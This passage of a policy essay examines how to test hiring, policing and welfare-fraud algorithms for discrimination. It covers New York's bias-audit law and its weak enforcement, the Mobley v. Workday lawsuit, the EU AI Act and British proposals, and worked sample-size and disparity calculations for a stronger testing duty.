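In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors concluded that DCWP had not designed or carried out an effective system.

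DCWP relied mainly on complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reported that the agency had received only two about hiring tools. To find out why there were so few, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

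Misrouted calls explain only part of the low number of complaints. If real callers got through as often as the auditors did, two complaints would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. The larger problem is that applicants can rarely see anything to complain about. A rejected applicant who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, used a tool the law does not cover, or had a person read the résumé.

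The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DLA Piper reports that the auditors found at least 17 potential problems where DCWP had found one. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could have several problems, so the number of companies at fault may be smaller than the number of problems.

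Those 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore covered the city's most visibly compliant employers, and could not show how many others used a tool that needed an audit but never commissioned one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer review of bias audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had identified. Its reply is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that waits for complaints will not find much evidence of violations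 that applicants cannot see.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office found that DCWP had this power but rarely used it.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reported in November that the city had given DCWP more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that in a speech shortly before an October council hearing on AI, he emphasised enforcing existing laws.

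In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP. It would run an online complaints portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These measures could improve enforcement, but neither would change which tools need an audit. As of November 2026, DCWP does not appear to have announced a fine for a missing or defective bias audit.

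### What a lawsuit can reach: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. A New York audit covers race but not age or disability, and the New York law does not apply to suppliers such as Workday.

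In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's main claims to continue. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening applicants to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether suppliers can face discrimination claims.

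The lawsuit's advantage over the audits is that a court can order a company to hand over evidence, including results it would never publish. Its disadvantage is that getting and using that evidence is slow and expensive. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, explain the three steps of an American disparate impact case, which resembles a British claim of indirect discrimination:

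1. The claimant shows that a practice produces systematically different outcomes for a protected group, usually with statistics.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important business need.
3. The claimant shows that the employer could have met that need in a less discriminatory way without undue hardship.

A published impact ratio would help a claimant with the first step but not the third. To prove that a fairer model was possible, the claimant might have to build one while the company withholds its model and training data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose an easier method, in which the claimant trains as few as seven small models and uses them to estimate how fair a large one could be at a given level of performance. The claimant would still need a sample of the company's data, and the experiments so far have used synthetic data.

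Employers may also now face less risk of federal enforcement. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts Title VII, the main American law against employment discrimination. Private claimants like Mobley can still sue, but they have far less money for experts than a federal agency does.

### A regulator that could look inside

Britain's ICO audited companies that make or provide AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from details such as their names, often without the candidates' knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

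An impact ratio could not have revealed either practice so directly. A ratio can look normal even if a few recruiters use an unlawful filter, and an audit based on guessed ethnicity may assign people to the wrong groups. The ICO could see how the products worked because it had access to the suppliers, whereas DCWP's review started with what employers had posted.

The ICO's published report did not name the suppliers or give error rates by group, so employers could not use it to choose a fairer product, and rejected applicants could not use it in court. The ICO was also enforcing data protection law, which overlaps with discrimination law but has different tests. In June 2025 the ICO made automated recruitment a priority and said it would scrutinise major employers and recruitment platforms. The suppliers showed willingness to change by accepting the 2024 recommendations, but a buyer would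 need new test results to know whether a particular tool had become fairer.

### Whether the law or the idea is at fault

The New York results mostly reflect the law's scope and enforcement. Employers largely decide whether they need an audit, DCWP seldom checks, and audits aren't collected centrally, so missing ones are hard to notice. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit. It would also let researchers tell which employers without a published audit are using a tool and which aren't.

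Even a wider law would leave a harder problem, because an employer that publishes a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence for the first step of a lawsuit. If an employer that stays silent has a 2% chance of receiving the maximum annual fine, its expected cost is about $11,000, the same as for a 3% chance of a settlement the size of iTutorGroup's. An employer with bad results might therefore decide that silence is cheaper, especially as its lawyers could argue that the tool is outside the law. Any law that requires employers to publish their own failings gives them an incentive to stay silent, but New York made that incentive unusually strong by combining small fines with very little checking.

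The law may still have had benefits that the published ratios don't show. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, although it used them elsewhere. Others may have replaced a biased product after a private audit. But an employer that drops a tool goes back to human recruiters, whose decisions need no bias audit, and applicants could end up worse off. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its caseworkers before it went back to relying on them.

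The trial was too weak to show whether compulsory audits reduce discrimination. It gives much better evidence against letting organisations decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them, which data to pool and, in practice, whether anyone sees the result.

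## What a stronger duty to test would require

New York City required tests of hiring software but in effect let employers decide whether the law applied to them. A stronger duty has to specify who must test, when, on what data, who sees the results and what happens if the system fails. Several governments have passed laws that cover some of these points.

### Duties in Europe and the United States

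The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, splits the work between suppliers and deployers. Its "high-risk" category includes facial recognition, hiring tools and systems that public bodies use to grant or withdraw benefits. Four of its articles bear most directly on discrimination:

- Article 10 requires suppliers to check their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must suit the people and places for which the system is intended.
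- Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.
- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the regulator.
- Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use and send the results to the regulator.

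The duty to stop in Article 26 is much stronger than anything in section 149. But the AI Act sets no error rate or ratio at which a deployer must conclude that rights are in danger. Under Article 13, suppliers must disclose how well the system performs for specific groups only "when appropriate".

These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether they catch discrimination. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems described above and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendment left the duties on data and human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

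Enforcement against public bodies may also be uneven. Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act's list of finable breaches omits Article 27. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

Colorado's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, as passed in May 2024, targeted discrimination more directly. It required suppliers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Deployers had to assess each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. They also had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general, but the Act did not specify a test for finding it. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026.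 The 2024 text is more useful as an example of how a duty could be designed than as evidence of its results.

American federal agencies briefly had something closer to a duty to test. A White House budget office memorandum of March 2024 required them to assess whether certain AI systems performed significantly differently across demographic groups in real-world conditions. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for its decisions. In April 2025 the next administration replaced the memorandum with one that still requires testing before use, an impact assessment and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, but no longer explicitly requires a comparison between groups.

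| | EU AI Act | Colorado's Act, 2024 text | US federal memorandum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Supplier tests; deployer monitors | Deployer assesses; supplier provides documents | The agency using the system |
| When | Before sale and throughout use | Yearly and after substantial changes | Before use and periodically afterwards |
| On what data | Data suited to the intended people and setting | Not specified | Conditions that reflect expected real use |
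| Who sees the results | Regulator; the public sees a summary of some public bodies' assessments | Attorney general, on request | The agency; the public sees a list of uses |
| What happens on failure | Deployer suspends use and notifies the regulator | Deployer reports discrimination within 90 days | Agency stops a use that breaks the rules, unless an official grants a waiver |

### Britain's proposals

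In a September 2026 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 findings. The Bill would grade duties by risk, require approval before anyone supplied or used a system that posed a high risk to human rights, and ban some uses. Every organisation in the supply chain would owe a duty of "due diligence", meaning reasonable checks to prevent harm. This duty would cover the fraud model's supplier, which now owes no equality duty.

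The committee also wants a single AI regulator with power to penalise wrongdoing. According to Computer Weekly, existing regulators such as the ICO and EHRC told the inquiry that they cannot refuse or pre-approve new AI products. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. This would undercut a defence that South Wales Police and the DWP both used.

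The report does not draft clauses, so it leaves open whether due diligence would include measuring errors by group. The government's reply was due on 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, said ministers had still not issued one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also found gaps in access to models, independent verification and the power to stop a system, but it focused mainly on the most advanced general-purpose AI.

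Plans for facial recognition are further along. In November the Home Office promised independent bias tests, a new watchdog and a statutory code that would set standards for all police forces. The announcement does not say whether forces must repeat the tests after an update, test their own cameras or publish the results.

In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a technology works, which safeguards the statute itself would contain, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November the commissioner was still waiting for ministers to bring the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology eight days later.

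The framework would extend to some other public bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes the framework's scope as law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, argued that it should cover law enforcement by councils, the tax authority and the DWP, including tools that profile people. Otherwise, a benefit fraud model might not need the bias test required for police facial recognition.

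Ministers could create part of a stronger duty without an AI Bill. Section 153 of the *Equality Act 2010* lets them add specific duties by regulation to help public authorities perform the general duty, and section 155 lets those regulations cover purchasing. Ministers could therefore require English public bodies to test AI systems and to buy only from suppliers that cooperate with the testing. The regulations could not bind private employers or put a duty directly on suppliers.

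### What the duty would contain

A test result applies to one version of the software at one threshold, so the duty should apply to that specific combination. The deployer would record the version and threshold in the test report, the equality assessment and the operating log. An outsider could then check whether the three records match, which nobody could do from Essex Police's early documents.

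The first test should take place before the system affects anyone. For facial recognition, this would be a field test on the deployer's own cameras, like the one Cambridge researchers ran in Essex. For a fraud model, the department would run the software on its recent claims, then have staff who cannot see the scores check the flagged claims and a random sample of the rest.

Police can call a deployment a trial without properly testing the technology. University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* summarises a study of police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. Karen Yeung and a co-author found that London's ten trials used real suspects, led to real arrests and made no attempt to assess harm to the public. They also found a "presumption to intervene" among officers after an alert. A proper field test would use consenting volunteers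 and measure both how often the software produces wrong alerts and how officers respond to them.

Once the system is live, the deployer should count outcomes by group at every stage, including what staff do with each flag, and keep checking a random sample of people the system did not flag. It should repeat the original test at least once a year and whenever the version, threshold, staff procedure or affected population changes. Keeping the original test cases makes repeating it much cheaper. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system already takes on the supplier's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

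Suppliers would have to hand over their own results by group, give notice of updates and allow independent testing. Before first use and then at fixed intervals, the deployer would publish the number of people in each group, the number of errors, and the version and threshold tested. Raw counts are better than ratios because readers can use the counts to calculate any measure they like and see how small the groups are.

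#### When a system must stop

The duty also needs to set in advance the disparity at which the deployer must suspend the system. Suppose the limit is reached when the model refers honest claimants in one group at 1.25 times the rate in the comparison group. A large department's model refers 100 of 2,000 honest claimants in Group A, the comparison group, and 40 of 400 in Group B. The ratio is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.8, which is entirely above the limit. A small council gets the same ratio from 25 of 500 and 10 of 100, but its interval of about 1.0 to 4.0 includes the limit.

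Requiring proof of a breach could let the council keep using its system for years because it had little data, but suspending systems on the ratio alone would stop many because of chance. A sensible compromise would be to suspend a system at once when the whole interval is above the limit. When only the ratio is above it, the deployer could have six months to collect more data, with a second official checking every referral, and would then have to stop using the system unless the ratio had fallen below the limit.

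The trigger also needs a minimum amount of harm. Otherwise it would penalise changes like the higher threshold in the laboratory's Cognitec test, which prevented most false leads but at first increased the ratio between groups.

Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. An authority that tests each month's data separately at the usual 5% cut-off has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, even when the groups face identical risks. A monthly cut-off of about 0.4% would keep that chance near 5%, but would make real disparities harder to detect. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for treating auditing as a statistical problem of this kind, in which auditors continuously estimate the risk that a live system is breaking a stated limit.

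Somebody outside the organisation should have to approve a restart. Police chiefs reversed their move to a higher threshold within a month because forces wanted more leads, and no outsider had a say.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a facial recognition system falsely flags 1 in 5,000 people in one group and 1 in 2,500 in another. To detect this difference, a tester needs people who are not on the watchlist, because only they can trigger a false alert. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

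*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates, 0.0002 and 0.0004. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance cut-off, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The square of the first bracket is about 7.85, the second bracket is 0.0005998, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.00000004. The test therefore needs about 118,000 people in each group.

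The sample has to be so large because false alerts are so rare. Even with 118,000 people per group, the tester would expect only about 24 false alerts in one group and 47 in the other. With 1,000 people per group, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the most likely result would be no false alerts in either group.

Ten walks past the camera by one volunteer provide less information than one walk each by ten volunteers, because some faces trigger false alerts repeatedly. If the correlation between one person's walks were 0.5, the tester would need 5.5 times as many walks as if every walk were independent, or nearly 650,000 per group. That would take about 65,000 volunteers per group instead of 11,800.

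Other comparisons need far fewer people. All the figures below use the same cut-off and the same 80% chance of detection.

| What the test compares | Rates in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---:|
| False alerts, twofold difference | 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,500 | 118,000 |
| False alerts, tenfold difference | 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 | 5,300 |
| False alerts, twofold difference, with a watchlist 90 times as long | 1.8% and 3.5% | 1,300 |
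| Correct matches for people on the watchlist | 50% and 60% | 385 |
| Honest claimants flagged by a fraud model | 5% and 10% | 430 |

The third row shows how much the National Physical Laboratory's long watchlists help. If the force's normal list has 2,000 photographs, a list of 180,000 produces about 90 times as many false alerts, so a test can detect the same disparity with 1,300 people per group. This assumes that the ratio between the groups stays the same on the longer list, which may not be true if the lists have different ethnic mixes. Even 1,300 per group is far more than the 401 recruits in the laboratory's whole Corsight analysis.

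A simpler question is whether the false positive rate is acceptably low for every group. If *n* independent people pass without a false alert, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The tester therefore needs 3,000 people in a group to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 15,000 to show that it is below 1 in 5,000. A duty to publish these upper limits would stop an organisation from presenting zero errors in a tiny sample as proof of fairness.

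### Small forces and councils

Live use doesn't solve the problem for a small police force. If 3% of passers-by are Black and the force compares them with everyone else, it needs about 80,000 Black passers-by instead of 118,000, because the comparison group is so large. To reach that number, it would have to scan about 2.7 million faces, slightly more than Essex Police scanned in its first 76 deployments. A force that scans 10,000 faces a month would need 22 years, and by then it would have changed its software many times. It would also have to know the ethnicity of people whose data it deletes.

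A council with a fraud model is in a better position, but it may still need many years of data. Suppose 2,000 honest people claim each year, 200 of them from a minority group. If the model flags 5% of the majority and 10% of the minority, the council needs about 300 minority claimants to detect the difference, or a year and a half of data. If it flags 6.25% of the minority, 1.25 times the majority's rate, the council needs about 3,200, or 16 years of data.

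National testers should measure rare errors for each version of a product, and small deployers should be allowed to use only the versions and thresholds that have passed. Requiring every small organisation to prove that its system has no modest disparity would be pointless. Councils using the same fraud model could pool their results, as long as each also published its own counts, because pooled hiring audits have hidden large local disparities.

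Local tests would still be useful. With 100 volunteers on the watchlist, the share recognised would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is too wide to compare ethnic groups, but narrow enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the laboratory's and Cambridge's overall results for the Essex software.

### Collecting sensitive data

People may reasonably be reluctant to tell a fraud department their ethnicity or religion. Data protection law gives such information extra protection, but paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018* allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, including by comparing how a system treats different groups. They cannot use it to make decisions about the individual, and a person can tell them in writing to stop using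 their data. Age and sex are not in the specially protected categories.

The EU's rule is narrower. As passed in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

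Such conditions are sensible for a British deployer too. An independent statistical team could hold the ethnicity data, link it to outcomes and return only totals, so that caseworkers never saw the data. For facial recognition, volunteers can consent to provide their ethnicity, and the police need not record the crowd's ethnicity.

When official records are incomplete, the team could survey a random sample of claimants after their cases close, when people may answer more freely because the department can no longer hold their answers against them. If people who skip an optional question differ from those who answer it, a random sample of 1,000 with thorough follow-up of people who don't reply can be more useful than optional answers from 100,000.

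Researchers can also estimate ethnicity from names, postcodes or country of birth. This is cheap, but errors in the estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a model flags 5% of 900 people in Group A and 10% of 100 people in Group B. The estimates correctly place 80 of the Group B members but put the other 20 in Group A, and they put 45 Group A members in Group B. If these errors are unrelated to who is flagged, the measured rates would be about 5.1% for Group A and 8.2% for Group B, reducing the apparent gap from 5 percentage points to about 3.

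| Group according to the proxy | People | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 875 | 44.75 | 5.1% |
| B | 125 | 10.25 | 8.2% |

The true ratio is 2.0, but the analyst finds 1.6. The analyst can also overestimate the ratio if the proxy is linked to the risk of a flag. For example, when the analyst infers ethnicity from postcode and the model also uses postcode, the analyst may mistake a difference between neighbourhoods for one between ethnic groups. Proxies are good enough to show that a closer look is needed, and a survey of a few hundred people can show how often the proxies are wrong. Organisations should not attach inferred characteristics to individuals' files. The ICO found some recruitment tools doing this.

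### Cost and commercial secrecy

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act will cost organisations €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers all compliance, not only tests for discrimination, and a field test with hundreds of paid volunteers could cost much more. Even the lower figure might exceed what a small council saves by using a cheap product.

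Sharing costs weakens this objection. If 30 forces use the same version, each pays £10,000 for a £300,000 test. The heaviest duties should also apply only to systems that can seriously affect people, so a tool that picks garages for inspection does not need a laboratory test. But if a system delays payments or triggers arrests, a body that cannot afford its share of the test probably cannot afford the system either, because the people affected would suffer from its mistakes if it ran untested.

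Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection than suppliers suggest, because most of these tests do not require secret information. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Outside researchers usually have "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs and observe outputs. Trusted auditors may have "grey-box" access, which adds internal documents and controlled tests. A company's own staff have "white-box" access to the model and its training data. Black-box access is enough to count false alerts or wrongful referrals. Although NEC kept its training data secret in *Bridges*, the National Physical Laboratory later measured the software's errors.

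Explaining the cause of a disparity may require deeper access. A law could give that access to an auditor bound by confidentiality and still require the error rates to be published. Public bodies sometimes argue that openness would help fraudsters. That argument may justify hiding a fraud model's criteria, but it is hard to see how a fraudster could use the fact that the model wrongly refers 5% of honest claimants in one group and 10% in another.

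### Gaming the test and choosing the measure

Suppliers may design a product to pass the test rather than to treat people fairly. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests, and a 1990s dispute over whether Sun Microsystems had engineered a good score on a software benchmark. Suppliers would be tempted to do the same with a bias test if they knew which photographs or claims it contained. Testers can keep some cases secret, replace them regularly and compare the results with outcomes in actual use.

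Deployers can also game a ratio in a cruder way, by harming more people in the group that was treated better. Suppose a fraud model flags 50 of 1,000 honest claimants in Group A and 100 of 1,000 in Group B. If the department flags another 50 honest claimants in Group A at random, the ratio becomes 1.0. No one in Group B is better off, and 50 more people have their payments delayed. A duty should require deployers to report the number of people harmed as well as the ratio, and should not count a change as a correction if it only makes one group worse off. Deliberately flagging more people because of their race would also be direct discrimination.

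A harder objection is that experts disagree about which measure to use. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because nobody had specified the test in advance.

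When base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both sides at once, so lawmakers have to choose or make someone else choose. The choice should depend on who suffers from the error. For a model that delays honest people's payments, the most important measure is the share of honest people in each group whom it refers. For cameras used to find missing children, it is the share of those children whom the system fails to find. A regulator could fix the main measure for each type of system before anyone sees the results, and require the full counts so that critics can calculate the others. Systems should be tested even though people disagree about fairness, and that disagreement is a good reason to publish several measures.

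### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparity does not by itself show that a fairer system was available. The duty should require the deployer to look for one, because the deployer has the data and can try several versions at modest cost. Suppose the welfare department tests three versions of its model on 50,000 old claims. Staff know that 1,000 claims were wrong, and that the 49,000 honest claims came from 39,000 people in Group A and 10,000 in Group B.

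| Version | Wrong claims found | Honest Group A claimants flagged | Honest Group B claimants flagged | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current model | 600 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 2.2 |
| Without recent changes of address | 590 | 5.1% | 7.1% | 1.4 |
| Also without household size or postcode | 450 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 1.1 |

The second version flags 390 fewer honest people in Group B than the current model, but it flags 39 more in Group A and misses ten more wrong claims. Once the department has seen these figures, it would struggle to justify the current model. Compared with the second version, the third flags 160 fewer honest people in Group B and 39 fewer in Group A but misses 140 more wrong claims. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it, and a court might accept either choice.

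Cen and colleagues draw this trade-off as a "Pareto frontier", a curve showing the best performance any model can achieve at each level of disparity. A company whose model is far from the curve could have made it fairer without worsening its performance, but reducing disparity in a model on the curve would worsen its performance somewhat. They estimate the curve by training a few small models. This requires a sample of the company's data and rough figures for the size of its model and the amount of data behind it, but not the model itself.

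The method is promising for claimants, but it measures fairness by comparing how often a model selects each group, whether or not the selections are correct. This limit matters for fraud and policing, because someone who complains that a system wrongly flags honest people would need a version of the method based on errors.

The search should also include alternatives that are not models. The department could check a random sample of claims, apply a simple rule to the largest payments, or ask every claimant for one extra document. One of these might catch nearly as much fraud with a much smaller disparity. A supplier has little reason to suggest these alternatives, so the duty has to fall on the deployer.

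### Delay to useful systems

Testing takes time, and delay can hurt people. A force that waits six months for results may fail to find a missing child whom its cameras would have recognised. The prior approval that the Joint Committee proposes could take even longer if the regulator had too few staff. The commissioner's question about the watchdog's resources also applies here.

Much of the testing can happen while the old process continues. A department can run a fraud model alongside its caseworkers, record which claims the model would have flagged, and compare them with the claims the caseworkers flagged before the model affects anyone. If the model proves fairer and more accurate, the department has good evidence for switching quickly. The department would also learn how biased its caseworkers are, which it would need to know before deciding that delay was the safe choice.

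For urgent uses, a regulator could allow deployment in one area, with a strict threshold, a second check on every alert and an end date. The permission would lapse on that date unless the deployer had published its results. Without automatic expiry, an organisation that already has the system it wants has little reason to hurry the test. Essex Police kept using its cameras for six months after the Cambridge field test.
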